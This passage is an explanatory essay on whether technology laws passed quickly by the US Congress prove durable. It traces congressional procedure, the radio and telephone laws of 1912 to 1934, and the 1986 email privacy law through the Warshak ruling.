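# Do emergency or accelerated sessions of Congress produce durable technology law? The US record

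## How Congress speeds up, and how to tell whether a law lasts

The US Congress makes federal law through two chambers, the House of Representatives, with 435 voting members, and the Senate, with 100. The process is slow by design, but after an attack, a scandal or a court ruling, members sometimes write and pass a law within weeks or days. Congress passed several of the main US laws on communications, surveillance and the internet under that kind of pressure. In September 2026 members of the House asked its Speaker to cancel a recess and stay in session until Congress passed safeguards on artificial intelligence. Such a request assumes that more time in session produces a law and that a law made in a hurry lasts. Testing the first assumption takes some knowledge of procedure, while the second also needs an agreed definition of what it means for a law to last.

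### The ordinary path of a bill

*Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office, describes how a bill ordinarily moves through Congress. A member introduces the bill, and the chamber refers it to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair decides whether to take it up, and most bills go no further. If the chair does take it up, the committee may hold a hearing, where agencies, companies and citizens' groups testify about the bill's strengths and weaknesses. The committee then holds a markup, a meeting where members propose changes to the text, vote on them, and decide by majority whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

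In the House, majority party leaders choose which bills reach the floor. For a contested bill, the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of thirteen seats, first writes a "special rule" that sets the length of debate and the amendments members may offer. The House adopts the rule, debates the bill and passes it by simple majority.

A bare majority has no such control in the Senate. Senators who oppose a bill can filibuster it, prolonging debate to prevent a final vote, unless three-fifths of the Senate (usually 60 members) vote to limit debate. That vote, called cloture, takes time even when 60 senators support it. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two days of session later, and up to 30 hours of further consideration follow. Bringing the bill up for debate usually takes a similar multi-day process.

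Both chambers must then agree to the same text. Most often the second chamber accepts what the first one passed. When it does not, the two trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a single version. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress rarely overrides a veto, which requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

Much of this sequence is custom. No rule requires a hearing, and a bill can reach the floor without a committee reporting it, though this is less common. So Congress can hurry either by meeting on more days or by skipping steps.

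### Extraordinary sessions, and why Presidents stopped calling them

Congress can gain more days through an extraordinary session, also called a special session. Article II, section 3 of the Constitution lets the President convene both chambers, or either of them, "on extraordinary Occasions". According to the U.S. Senate, Presidents have called both chambers back 27 times, to deal with war and economic crisis. For totals that include sessions of the Senate alone, Pergram (2026), in *Why Trump may not be able to force Congress back*, gives 45, while government lawyers writing in 1989 gave "almost fifty". For lawmaking, 27 is the relevant figure, because the Senate met alone mainly to confirm a President's appointees.

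The power met a practical need, because a President who wanted a law in the summer often had no Congress in Washington to pass it. Until the Twentieth Amendment took effect in January 1934, Congress convened each year on the first Monday in December, and a newly elected Congress typically waited thirteen months after the election to begin regular business, according to the notes in the official table *Sessions of Congress, 1st-112th Congresses, 1789-2011*. Some sessions were also very short. One ran only from December 1908 to March 1909, according to the House's list *60th to 79th Congresses (December 2, 1907 to August 2, 1946)*.

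Harry Truman was the last President to use the power to call Congress into special session. On 15 July 1948 he issued *Proclamation 2796* (Truman, 1948), which summoned both chambers for 26 July. He asked them for an eight-point plan on inflation, housing and aid to children, low-paid workers and the elderly, along with action on energy, federal salaries and civil rights. Congress passed financing for housing and ignored the rest, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *President Harry S. Truman's special Joint Session*. Pergram counts two bills, neither of which satisfied Truman. The session lasted thirteen days, and Truman spent the autumn campaigning against a "Do Nothing Congress". The episode shows that a President can bring members back to the Capitol but cannot make them vote for anything.

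Presidents have had little reason to try again, because the regular session now runs through most of the year, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016) notes. Members do not necessarily meet on many more days than they used to. The House met on 109 calendar days in 1948 and 175 in 1950, according to its table *80th to 89th Congresses (1947–1967)*. In 2025 it met on 172, as the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Calendars, Final* records, and the Senate met on 202, according to the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). But the long gap between meetings has disappeared. In 1947 the House left on 28 July and returned on 17 November only because Truman had called it back, whereas in 2025 it met in every month. Even the break at the end of a Congress has nearly closed. The Congressional Research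 Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* reports that the final session ran into January in eight of the past nine Congresses.

Some of those modern meetings are a formality. The House met nine times in August 2025, always on a Tuesday or a Friday. Neither chamber may adjourn for more than three days without the other's consent, so during a break each can hold "pro forma" sessions, which usually last a few moments, to avoid needing that consent. Pergram argues that a President cannot recall a Congress that is formally still meeting, citing *NLRB v. Canning* (2014), in which the Supreme Court accepted that pro forma sessions count as sessions. The Justice Department's *The President's Authority to Convene the Senate* (1989) interprets the recall power more broadly, as covering breaks within a session. *Canning* does not settle the question because it concerned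 the President's power to fill posts while the Senate is away, and no President has tested the recall power in this way.

The puzzle matters little in practice. Congress normally adjourns for the year with standing permission for its leaders to call members back, and those leaders control the schedule during shorter breaks.

### What a cancelled recess buys

In practice, an "emergency session" today therefore means that leaders cancel or shorten a recess, a scheduled break in which a chamber holds no votes. Demands for one are common and often fail. In July 2026 President Trump pressed the Senate majority leader, John Thune, to keep the Senate in Washington through August. Thune answered that senators "could stay here till Christmas" without changing the situation, according to Roll Call's *Trump to Senate* (2026). In mid-September both chambers were back for the first time since 23 July,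 according to ABC News' *Military funding, AI and more* (2026). Two days later Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled a planned day of votes ahead of a six-week recess, according to CBS News' *House cancels votes, cutting week short before adjourning until after midterms* (2026).

Thune's answer is right about some bills and wrong about others. Extra days do nothing for a bill that lacks 60 votes in the Senate, unless the delay itself changes minds. They also do little for a bill everyone accepts, because the Senate can pass it without calling members back. Pergram notes that in the spring of 2026 the Senate passed a funding plan for the Department of Homeland Security during a meeting scheduled as pro forma. A cancelled recess helps bills that have the votes for cloture but lack the several days of floor time it takes, and bills that still need a markup no committee has found time for.

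### Procedures that leave out steps

Congress usually saves far more time by skipping steps than by adding days. The House's main way to skip steps is suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting, or 290 if every member votes. In 2021 and 2022 the House used it for 783 of the 1,106 measures that reached the floor, or 71 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025). Members spent under 11 minutes on the average motion. Most of these measures were uncontroversial, such as bills naming federal buildings.

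The procedure also lets members pass a bill that no committee has reported, or one that nobody had introduced before. The motion can include privately negotiated changes, and the House takes no separate vote on them. Usually nobody truly opposed to the bill claims the half of the debate time reserved for opponents. Since 2025 the House has confined suspension votes to Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays, but it can add days by adopting a special rule.

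Bills that pass the House quickly often don't pass the Senate. Of the 607 House bills that the House first took up under suspension in those two years, the Senate passed 175, or 29 percent. The Senate's own shortcut is unanimous consent, in which a senator asks the chamber to pass a bill and it passes at once if nobody objects. Because one objection blocks this route, leaders first check whether any senator plans to object. A senator who warns them of an objection has placed a "hold" on the bill.

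Together, these two procedures can make a law in a day. The House suspends its rules and passes a bill in the morning, the Senate passes the identical text by unanimous consent in the afternoon, and the President signs it that evening. This speed requires wide agreement. Suspension takes a two-thirds vote in the House instead of a simple majority, and a single senator can block unanimous consent, whereas cloture needs only 60 votes. A law made this way had very broad support, or at least no determined opponent, on the day it passed, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone had examined the text.

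Congress can also attach a proposal to a must-pass bill, one it cannot easily let fail, usually on spending or defence. The Senate generally lets its members offer amendments on unrelated subjects. The House normally does not, but a special rule can waive the ban. New subjects can also enter when the two chambers negotiate a final text, and once a conference committee has produced its version, neither chamber can amend it. Members then vote on the whole package, and the President signs or vetoes it as a whole. The proposal therefore needs neither a two-thirds majority nor unanimous consent in the Senate. It can even pass without majority support of its own if enough opponents would rather accept it than face a government shutdown or an unfunded army.

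### Three measures of speed

The speed of a law can be measured in several ways, and the choice of measure changes which laws look hasty. The most obvious measure is the number of days from the event that put the subject on the agenda (an attack, disaster, scandal or court ruling) to the President's signature. This reflects the pressure that members felt, but it is hard to apply when a problem built up over years and had no clear starting date.

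The number of days from introduction to signature is easier to look up but misleads more often. A bill dies at the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, so a six-year-old proposal may have an introduction date from last month. When a proposal is attached to a spending bill, the spending bill's date doesn't show how old the proposal is.

The remaining measure is whether, before the triggering event, committees had held hearings on the subject and somebody had already drafted a bill, agency rule or treaty. Two laws on data theft, for example, could each be signed 30 days after the same break-in at a bank. For the first, sponsors reused a draft that a committee had marked up two years earlier after hearing witnesses. Staff wrote the second in the week after the break-in. The two laws may be identical on both calendar measures, but critics had two years to find mistakes in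 the first and a few days to find them in the second. Of the three measures, this one is the most likely to bear on quality and the hardest to express as a number.

### Five tests of durability

Durability is judged here by five tests: whether the law is in force, whether courts have upheld it, whether anybody enforces it, whether it is settled without repeated emergency renewals, and whether it still suits the technology.

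A hypothetical law shows how the results can differ. Suppose a company sells recordings from its customers' video doorbells, a scandal follows, and 40 days later the President signs a Doorbell Privacy Act. The Act bars makers from selling recordings "stored in the device", makes it a crime for anyone to publish a recording of a visitor without consent, and gives an agency the power to inspect makers, which a sunset clause ends after three years unless Congress renews it. Ten years later, the Act might stand as follows.

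| Test | What passing means | The Doorbell Privacy Act after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Congress has not repealed or replaced the law, and it has not expired | Passes: all of it is still on the books |
| Upheld in court | Judges have heard a challenge and left the law standing | Mixed: the ban on sales stands, but an injunction blocks the ban on publishing because it restricts speech |
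| Enforced | Officials or private plaintiffs bring cases, or companies obey because they expect them to | Weak: the agency has brought two cases |
| Settled | Congress has not had to rescue the law with repeated last-minute extensions | Fails: Congress has extended the inspection power five times, twice within hours of its expiry |
| Suited to the technology | The wording still reaches the conduct that prompted the law | Fails: makers now keep recordings on their own servers, outside the phrase "stored in the device" |

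Anyone who looked only at the first row would call the Act a success. The table also shows why the tests work best on separate provisions. A single verdict on a whole statute would hide the differences between a ban that stands, another that a court has blocked, and a power that keeps expiring.

Several of the tests call for judgment. A law that nobody has challenged has neither passed nor failed in court, possibly because nobody has ever felt its effect. Few enforcement cases can mean either neglect or compliance, and known violations that officials left alone suggest neglect. A renewal that Congress planned and debated does not count against a law, but repeated extensions of a few months do when members can neither agree on the law nor let it expire. The test of fit with technology is the loosest of the five. One reasonable way to apply it is to imagine the triggering event happening with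 today's products and ask whether the law's wording would still cover it.

### Why survival alone proves little

A federal statute without a sunset clause stays in force until Congress acts against it, and repealing it takes another law. The repeal bill needs a committee chair willing to take it up (or leaders willing to bypass the committee), a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, identical text from both chambers and the President's signature. The same requirements that slow new laws therefore protect existing ones. Forty-one senators can block a repeal that the other 59 support. If the President vetoes the repeal, 34 senators are enough to prevent an override.

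A law passed in haste has the same procedural protection from repeal as one passed carefully. Suppose Congress passes a bill in one day, under suspension in the House and by unanimous consent in the Senate. If the law turns out badly, a single senator can object to repealing it by unanimous consent, and the repeal must then go through cloture like any contested bill. A law may last twenty years because it works, because the people it favours have learned to defend it, or because no committee has revisited it.

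Whether a law is still in force is the weakest of the five tests, except for provisions with a sunset clause, which expire unless Congress acts. The other tests are more informative because a law can fail them without a vote in Congress. Judges can strike it down, officials can decline to apply it, and engineers can build products that its wording does not cover.

A law could pass all five tests and still not be a good one. Suppose the Doorbell Privacy Act had required only a printed warning on every box. Courts would probably uphold the rule, makers would obey it, and Congress would never need to renew it, yet it might protect no one if buyers threw the box away. A temporary measure can also do its job, expire on schedule, and so fail the in-force test. Whether a law did any good depends on what happened to the harm it was aimed at and what the law cost. Durability is easier to establish,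 from statutes, court rulings and enforcement records. But the survival of a quickly made law means little without a comparison to how a slowly made law on a similar subject fared under the same protection.

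## Radio and telephone law, 1912 to 1934

Most of the work on the Radio Act of 1912, the first federal law to license radio stations, came before the *Titanic* sailed. The ship sank on 15 April 1912, killing more than 1,500 people, and President William Howard Taft signed the act on 13 August, 120 days later. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, however, presents the law as a response to the disaster, saying that Congress began to regulate transmissions after an investigation found that radio interference had contributed to delays in the rescue.

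### Drafts from before the sinking

In 1906 delegates from 27 nations met in Berlin and agreed on a convention for radio, which then meant messages in telegraph code, mostly between ships and shore. The convention called on governments to license their stations and obliged coastal stations to accept messages from any ship, whichever company made its equipment. American delegates signed it. The Senate held hearings in 1908, radio companies objected, and the treaty then sat in committee for almost four years, according to Linwood Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963).

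Meanwhile a collision led to a narrower law. On 23 January 1909 the liner *Republic* and another ship collided in fog off Nantucket. The *Republic*'s operator radioed for help, and rescuers saved almost everyone aboard. Within four weeks a House committee had approved a bill requiring radio on ocean-going passenger ships. Shipowners wanted protection against a cartel of radio suppliers, and officials wanted the law to require that distress messages be passed on. That Congress ended in March before members could settle either issue.

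Taft then called the new Congress into extraordinary session on 15 March 1909 to revise the tariff. Senator William Frye introduced a similar radio bill, but members worked on the tariff until August and put off everything else. Frye's bill became law in June 1910, during a regular session and seventeen months after the collision. The bill already had public support, but the extraordinary session did not pass it because Taft had called members for another purpose.

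The 1910 law put more transmitters on the air but set no rules for using them. Amateurs, companies and naval operators drowned out one another's messages. Representative Ernest Roberts proposed a seven-member board that would write rules for every station within 30 days of organising. A House subcommittee opened hearings on the plan in February 1910. Amateurs and the firms that sold them equipment protested, and Congress adjourned without acting.

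In late 1911, the members of the Berlin convention withdrew the American invitation to their planned London conference because the United States had never ratified the treaty. This embarrassment finally prompted the Senate to act. Its foreign relations committee reopened the matter on 21 February 1912. According to the online archive United States Early Radio History, the full Senate ratified the convention on 3 April, twelve days before the *Titanic* sank.

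Ratification meant that Congress needed a law to carry out the treaty, and a Senate subcommittee was already writing one. It had studied two bills and disliked both, partly because they gave executive departments too much power. The departments drafted a substitute at its request, and the subcommittee heard objections from the Marconi company and other radio firms. Howeth writes that the subcommittee had sent its bill on before the Titanic sank, and rejects the common view that the sinking was the compelling reason for the Act. The Senate bill number that Howeth gives for the substitute differs from the one on the printed Act, so members may have reintroduced the text. But Howeth describes most of the changes to it as minor, and the treaty it carried out was six years old.

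The sinking did make passage certain, as Howeth accepts, and it had a more direct effect on the ship law of 1910. The liner *Californian* had stopped for the night no more than 20 miles from the *Titanic*, but its only radio operator had gone off duty after sixteen hours. An amendment requiring two operators and a reserve power supply became law on 23 July 1912. Work on this amendment had also begun before the sinking. In November 1911 a steamer struck a reef near the Bahamas at night, and no ship answered its calls. William Jennings Bryan, three times the Democratic candidate for President, was a passenger, and he pressed Congress to strengthen the law.

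### Licences the Secretary could not refuse

The Radio Act (U.S. Congress, 1912) made it a crime to transmit across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. Offenders faced a fine of up to $500 and could lose their equipment. The statute itself contained nineteen numbered regulations. They kept private stations off the wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres, which the government wanted for its own use, and generally confined amateurs to 200 metres or less. Every station had to stop sending when it heard a distress call. Private operators who caused interference near naval stations had to stay silent for the first fifteen minutes of each hour. An owner who broke one of these regulations owed $100, a much lighter penalty than the one for operating without a licence, and this difference later mattered in court.

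The Secretary issued the licences but had no clear power to refuse one, as Congress intended. The House committee compared the system to the registration of about 25,000 merchant ships and wrote that the Secretary would have no discretion over who received a licence. The chairman of the Senate's commerce committee told colleagues that issuing licences would be compulsory. In October 1912, ten weeks after Taft signed the Act, the Attorney General advised the Secretary that Congress had kept the regulation of radio for itself.

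John Bottomley, who had represented the Marconi company at the Senate hearing, remarked a few months later that "more deliberate action would undoubtedly have produced a better result." But Congress had deliberated on the point that later undid the Act. Senators had considered bills that gave officials more power and rejected them. That choice was reasonable in 1912, when there were more than enough frequencies for the few radio stations. The drafters did not anticipate broadcasting, which nobody at the hearings could have studied because the industry did not yet exist.

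### How the 1912 Act broke down

Broadcasting to the public grew quickly after November 1920, when the Pittsburgh station KDKA read election results on the air. By 1923 the country had several hundred stations. The Act had set aside no frequencies for them, so the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, chose two and assigned every broadcaster to one of them. Hoover wrote in the magazine Radio Broadcast that the situation was "simply intolerable" and that the department had no adequate remedy of its own.

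Hoover's first court defeat over radio licensing came in a case brought by Intercity Radio, a telegraph company that sent commercial messages from New York. Its licence expired in November 1921, and Hoover declined to issue a new one because no wavelength was free of interference. Intercity sued, and in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.*, Van Orsdel (1923) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the Secretary had to grant a licence to any qualified applicant. Hoover's only discretion was in choosing the wavelength that would cause the least interference.

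Hoover built a system on the authority he had left. On the advice of national conferences of the radio industry, the Commerce Department divided the spectrum into bands and gave broadcasters 96 channels. When those filled up, it made stations share channels and limited their power and hours. By November 1925, almost 600 stations occupied the channels, with at least one on each, and 175 applications were waiting. Another conference that month opposed widening the broadcast band or cutting hours again, and asked Congress for a law.

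Zenith Radio Corporation, a manufacturer with a station outside Chicago, tested whether Hoover could enforce any of this. Its licence allowed it to broadcast for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. In December 1925 Zenith broadcast at other hours and on a wavelength that the United States had left to Canada. The government prosecuted Zenith, which admitted the facts but disputed the law.

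Wilkerson (1926), in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, decided the case on 16 April 1926. The judge's reasoning ran in four steps:

- Congress had written its own regulations into the Act and had given the Secretary no express power to add others.
- The phrase in the Act about a station's licensed hours appeared to concern time-sharing with naval stations, and did not clearly cover a division of time between two private ones.
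- If the phrase did reach that far, Congress had supplied no standard for choosing between Zenith and General Electric, which raised doubts about whether the Act was constitutional.
- A criminal statute must plainly cover the conduct, and Congress had attached its own lighter penalties to breaches of the regulations.

Wilkerson found for Zenith and left the remaining questions undecided. He was one trial judge ruling on one criminal charge, and his decision was hard to reconcile with the 1923 decision, which had let Hoover pick wavelengths. But on 8 July 1926 the acting Attorney General, William Donovan, extended Wilkerson's ruling to all stations, advising that the Secretary could not regulate their frequency, power or hours. The next day Hoover gave up and asked broadcasters to regulate themselves.

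Almost 200 new stations opened between July 1926 and February 1927, adding to the 600 or so that had existed in late 1925. The new stations used whatever frequencies they liked, and older ones changed channels and raised their power. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard."

By the five tests, the 1912 Act remained law for more than fourteen years, but its control over broadcasting was weak from the start. Congress passed a new law four years after the first court defeat. Everyone involved could see the problem for most of that time, but Congress acted only after the last improvised control had ended.

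### The Radio Act of 1927

President Calvin Coolidge appealed to Congress on 7 December 1926 to pass a radio law quickly. A stopgap joint resolution followed on 8 December. It limited the length of licences and required licensees to waive any claim to own a wavelength. The waiver was the more urgent condition because station owners had begun to assert property rights in their frequencies, and a court ruling in their favour could have severely limited what a future regulator could control.

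The full law took longer because members disagreed about who should regulate radio. Representative Wallace White's bill left that power with the Secretary of Commerce, assisted by an advisory committee, while Senator Clarence Dill's gave it to an independent commission. Radio Broadcast, which favoured Hoover's handling of the job, dismissed the talk of monopoly and autocracy as politics and wrote that Dill's side wanted to deny the Secretary the credit. White and Dill eventually co-wrote a compromise that gave a five-member commission full powers for one year, after which most of those powers would pass to the Secretary. Time reported that the Senate twice refused to send the bill back for further negotiation between the chambers. Coolidge signed it on 23 February 1927, 230 days after Donovan's opinion.

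The new Federal Radio Commission had powers that Hoover had lacked. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*, it granted licences for up to three years, set frequencies, power and hours, and could reject an applicant. It judged whether a station would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase that supplied, at least in general terms, the standard Wilkerson had looked for and not found.

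The compromise worked less neatly in practice. Congress failed to confirm Henry Bellows, one of the first commissioners, and he resigned to go back to running a station, as Radio Broadcast reported with regret. The commission's authority came up for renewal within a year, and members of Congress then added the Davis Amendment, which required equal radio service for every region, according to the reference article *Radio Act*. Congress had also let the appeals court in Washington revise the commission's decisions as it saw fit. In 1930 the Supreme Court ruled that this made the lower court part of the administration, so the justices had no jurisdiction over its radio cases. Congress amended the clause the same year to limit review to questions of law, and the Supreme Court accepted the change in 1933.

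These defects were real, and some look like the result of a bargain made under pressure, but none was fatal. The one-year limit forced Congress to reopen the law while the subject was fresh, and Congress kept the commission until it replaced it with a larger one.

### The Communications Act of 1934

The Communications Act, which Congress passed in an ordinary session in 1934, contained little new on radio. It replaced the Radio Commission with a seven-member Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also regulated interstate telephone and telegraph service. The Act kept the basic radio provisions of the 1927 Act, including the public-interest test and the repaired appeals clause. In 1943 the Supreme Court noted that the aims of the legislation had stayed substantially the same since 1927.

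That 1943 case was the main test of the commission's power. The FCC had written rules against contracts that tied local stations to the national networks, and NBC and CBS sued. They argued that the Act did not authorise the rules, that "public interest" was too vague a grant of power if it did, and that the rules violated free speech. The justices rejected all three arguments. They reasoned that the spectrum did not have room for everyone who wanted to use it, so someone had to choose, and Congress could leave that choice to a commission with a broad instruction.

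The 1934 Act, with many amendments, is still in force in December 2026, and the FCC still issues licences under the public-interest standard. The contrast with the 1912 law lies more in how the laws were drafted than in how quickly they passed. In 1912 Congress fixed wavelengths in the statute and withheld discretion from the official in charge, so a new use of radio required a new law. From 1927 Congress set a purpose and let a commission adjust the details. This made the law easier to keep but also harder to challenge, and in 1938 one radio specialist called a broadcaster's chances of winning an appeal "infinitesimal". The approach did not guarantee good results for listeners. At the end of 1938, stations tied to the national networks used 97 percent of the country's night-time broadcasting power.

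### The Willis-Graham Act and the session of 1921

One telephone law, the Willis-Graham Act, did come from an extraordinary session. President Warren Harding called Congress together on 11 April 1921, chiefly to deal with taxes and the tariff, and signed the act sixty days later, on 10 June. It let competing telephone companies merge, exempt from the antitrust laws, if the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railways and telephones, approved.

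The dispute behind it began long before the session. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its local companies, together called the Bell System, held nearly all American telephones until a key patent lapsed in 1894. About 6,000 independent companies then started up, and by 1907 Bell's share had fallen to about half. Hundreds of towns had two systems whose customers could not call each other. But competition also let customers typically reach five to ten times as many people as before, for less than a single connection had cost under the monopoly.

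AT&T began buying its rivals, and the Justice Department threatened to sue. In December 1913 the company's vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, promised in a letter that AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors over the regulator's objection. Officials soon relaxed the last promise. From 1917 AT&T could buy an independent if it sold the same number of telephone connections to independents elsewhere, according to *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast.

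A hurried wartime law then changed the debate over telephone policy. A member introduced a bill for a federal takeover of the telephone system on 27 June 1918, and a House committee held hearings five days later with three government officials as the only witnesses. The Post Office ran the network from 1 August 1918 for exactly one year. It raised rates, clashed with the unions and still lost money. By mid-1919 the companies, state regulators and workers all wanted the lines returned, and Congress returned them. The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, used the hearings to propose that telephone and telegraph companies should be allowed to merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved.

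Willis-Graham enacted nearly the same idea for telephones two years later, so the sixty days cover only the final stage. By 1921 the proposal was at least two years old, the dispute over duplicate systems was more than twenty years old, and federal officials had been approving exchanges of territory for four years. Some of the independent companies, the law's supposed victims, also wanted it. According to the website History of Computer Communications, many independents by then hoped to sell to Bell, and mergers also needed the consent of state authorities.

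Between 1921 and 1934, the Interstate Commerce Commission used its new power to approve 271 of the 274 acquisitions put before it. It may have barely reviewed them, or companies may have brought only agreed sales in towns where two telephone systems made little sense. Bell's share of telephones suggests that the Act eased a consolidation already in progress. The share rose from about 50 percent in 1907 to 64 percent in 1921, or one percentage point a year, and then slightly faster, to 80 percent by 1934. By 1939 it was 83 percent, and Bell owned 98 percent of the long-distance wire.

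Congress copied the rule into the Communications Act of 1934 as section 221(a), with the FCC in place of the Interstate Commerce Commission. The rule lasted until the Telecommunications Act repealed it in February 1996, almost 75 years after Harding signed it. By the first test, then, a law from a called session did very well. Its usefulness is more doubtful. The exemption protected only approved mergers. It helped to complete the Bell monopoly, but it did not stop the Justice Department from suing AT&T under the antitrust laws in 1974 and securing the break-up of the Bell System in 1984, twelve years before the repeal.

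### Other technology laws from called sessions

Like Willis-Graham, the Act that returned the telephone and telegraph lines to their owners came from a session called by the president. Woodrow Wilson called the session in May 1919 and signed the Act on 11 July. The Act had served its purpose once the owners had their lines back.

The 1921 session that produced Willis-Graham also passed the Cable Landing License Act, which Harding signed on 27 May. It bars anyone from landing an undersea cable in the United States without a presidential licence, which the FCC now issues. A Senate subcommittee had held hearings on an earlier version the previous winter, after a dispute over a cable that Western Union wanted to land in Florida. The Act is still in force and now governs the fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic between continents. If the list extends to finance, the Securities Act of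 1933 also belongs on it.

In 1919 and 1921, as with the tariff in 1909, the President had called Congress back mainly for other business. The communications bills that passed had settled or nearly settled terms and few organised opponents. Frye's radio bill had the same advantages but still had to wait. Truman's extraordinary session was the last, so every federal law on computers and the internet has come from a regular session.

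## Two privacy laws of the 1980s: one studied at length, one prompted by a scandal

Regular sessions have produced technology law at very different speeds. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which still governs how American investigators obtain stored email, followed two years of hearings and a technical study. The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 followed a newspaper article about the films a judge had rented, though it was less hurried than that origin suggests. The 1986 Act has not aged well despite its longer preparation, while the 1988 Act remains relevant.

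### How Congress prepared the 1986 Act

In 1984 Senator Patrick Leahy asked the Attorney General whether the 1968 federal wiretap law covered electronic mail. The law applied only to communications that a person could overhear, so it did not cover text passing between computers. The Justice Department answered that protection depended on whether someone had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and admitted that this was "not always clear or obvious" in this field. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), traces the legislation to that exchange.

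A Senate subcommittee held its first hearing in September 1984. A House subcommittee then took evidence on four days between September 1985 and March 1986, according to the Department of Justice's list of the documents behind the law, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (P.L. 99-508)*.

Congress also had technical advice from its Office of Technology Assessment, which studied technology for members until 1995. The office surveyed federal agencies and found that 35 of 142 components used or planned to use electronic surveillance. Six of them listed the monitoring or interception of email. Its *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985) identified five points where an outsider could get at a message: in the sender's computer, in transit, in the recipient's mailbox, when printed for delivery, and in the copies the email company kept. Existing law offered little or no protection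 at most of these points.

The company's copies posed the hardest legal problem. In 1976 the Supreme Court had ruled that bank customers had no constitutional claim over the bank's records of their accounts, and a court might treat a mail company's files the same way. The study gave Congress three options: protect email at every stage as strongly as a sealed letter, set different levels of protection for different stages, or wait.

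Leahy and a Republican colleague, Charles Mathias, introduced a bill in September 1985, and the leaders of the House subcommittee introduced an identical one the same day. Telephone, email and software companies testified, along with the Justice Department and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The senators wrote a new bill in June 1986 to address objections from the department and radio hobbyists. The hobbyists feared prosecution for accidentally tuning in to a cellular call, so the subcommittee made only "intentional" interception a crime. The department won a longer list of felonies for which it could seek a wiretap. By autumn the ACLU, the US Chamber of Commerce, AT&T and IBM all supported the bill's principles.

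Even this bill picked up a late addition and used the fast procedures. After a Florida man nicknamed Captain Midnight jammed a satellite broadcast by the television channel HBO in 1986, the subcommittee added a ban on such interference at the FCC's request. The Congressional Record's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) shows that the House took up the bill on 23 June by suspension of the rules. The Senate took it up by unanimous consent on 1 October, and the House accepted the Senate's changes the next day. Senators voted without the committee's printed report, which is dated 17 October. President Ronald Reagan signed the Act on 21 October. The shortness of the floor debate mattered less here because the arguments had already taken place in committee.

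### An email on its 181st day

The part of the Act that covers stored messages, usually called the Stored Communications Act, distinguishes two kinds of company. An "electronic communication service" carries messages between users. A "remote computing service" stores or processes data for customers. What investigators need depends on the kind of company, the kind of information and the age of the message. The House Judiciary Committee's *Email Privacy Act* (2016), a report on a bill to repair the Act, sets out the tiers:

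| What investigators want | The least they need under the Act |
|---|---|
| Email in storage for 180 days or less | A warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause |
| Email in storage for longer, or files held by a remote computing service | A subpoena, or a court order based on "specific and articulable facts", with notice to the customer that a court can delay |
| Other records about the customer's use of the service | A court order on the same standard, without notice |
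| The customer's name, address and payment details | A subpoena, which an agency can sometimes issue without a judge, and without notice |

Suppose a supplier emails a shop owner about an invoice on 1 January, and the owner leaves the message on the mail company's server. A detective who wants it on 30 June needs a warrant, because the company has stored it for only 180 days. From 1 July a subpoena is enough, although the owner's interest in keeping the message private has not changed. If the owner had printed it and put it in a desk drawer, the detective would ordinarily still need a warrant to search the desk.

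The rule made sense in 1986. Subscribers dialled in to collect their mail, and operators often kept backup copies for about three months, according to the Senate committee. Calabrese (2015), testifying for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, explained that disk space was so expensive that nobody expected long-term storage. Lawmakers assumed that a user who left a message on a server for six months had abandoned it.

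When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it offered each user a gigabyte of free storage and encouraged people to stop deleting mail. After that, a message still on the server after six months was more likely to have been kept on purpose than abandoned, and the weaker rule for these older messages covered most of a typical user's archive. The Act also made protection depend on whether a message was in "electronic storage", a term whose definition confused the lower courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*.

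More study would probably not have prevented this, since the 1985 study had already offered Congress a better rule. Its first option would have protected email like a sealed letter at every stage, whatever the message's age. Congress chose graded protection instead, and may have had to, because the bill depended on the Justice Department's support. As with the Radio Act of 1912, Congress had deliberated on the provision that later failed.

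### *Warshak* and the repair that never passed

The main challenge to the 180-day rule came from Steven Warshak, whose company sold herbal pills called Enzyte. The company advertised them with invented doctors and a fabricated customer survey, and it charged customers for shipments they had not ordered. Investigators used a subpoena and a court order, without a warrant, to obtain about 27,000 of Warshak's emails from an internet provider.

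On 14 December 2010, in *United States v. Warshak*, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in email held by a provider. The government therefore needs a warrant to obtain it, and the Stored Communications Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it allows the government to do so without one. The emails nevertheless stayed in evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on the statute. The court upheld Warshak's fraud convictions but sent his sentence back for reconsideration.

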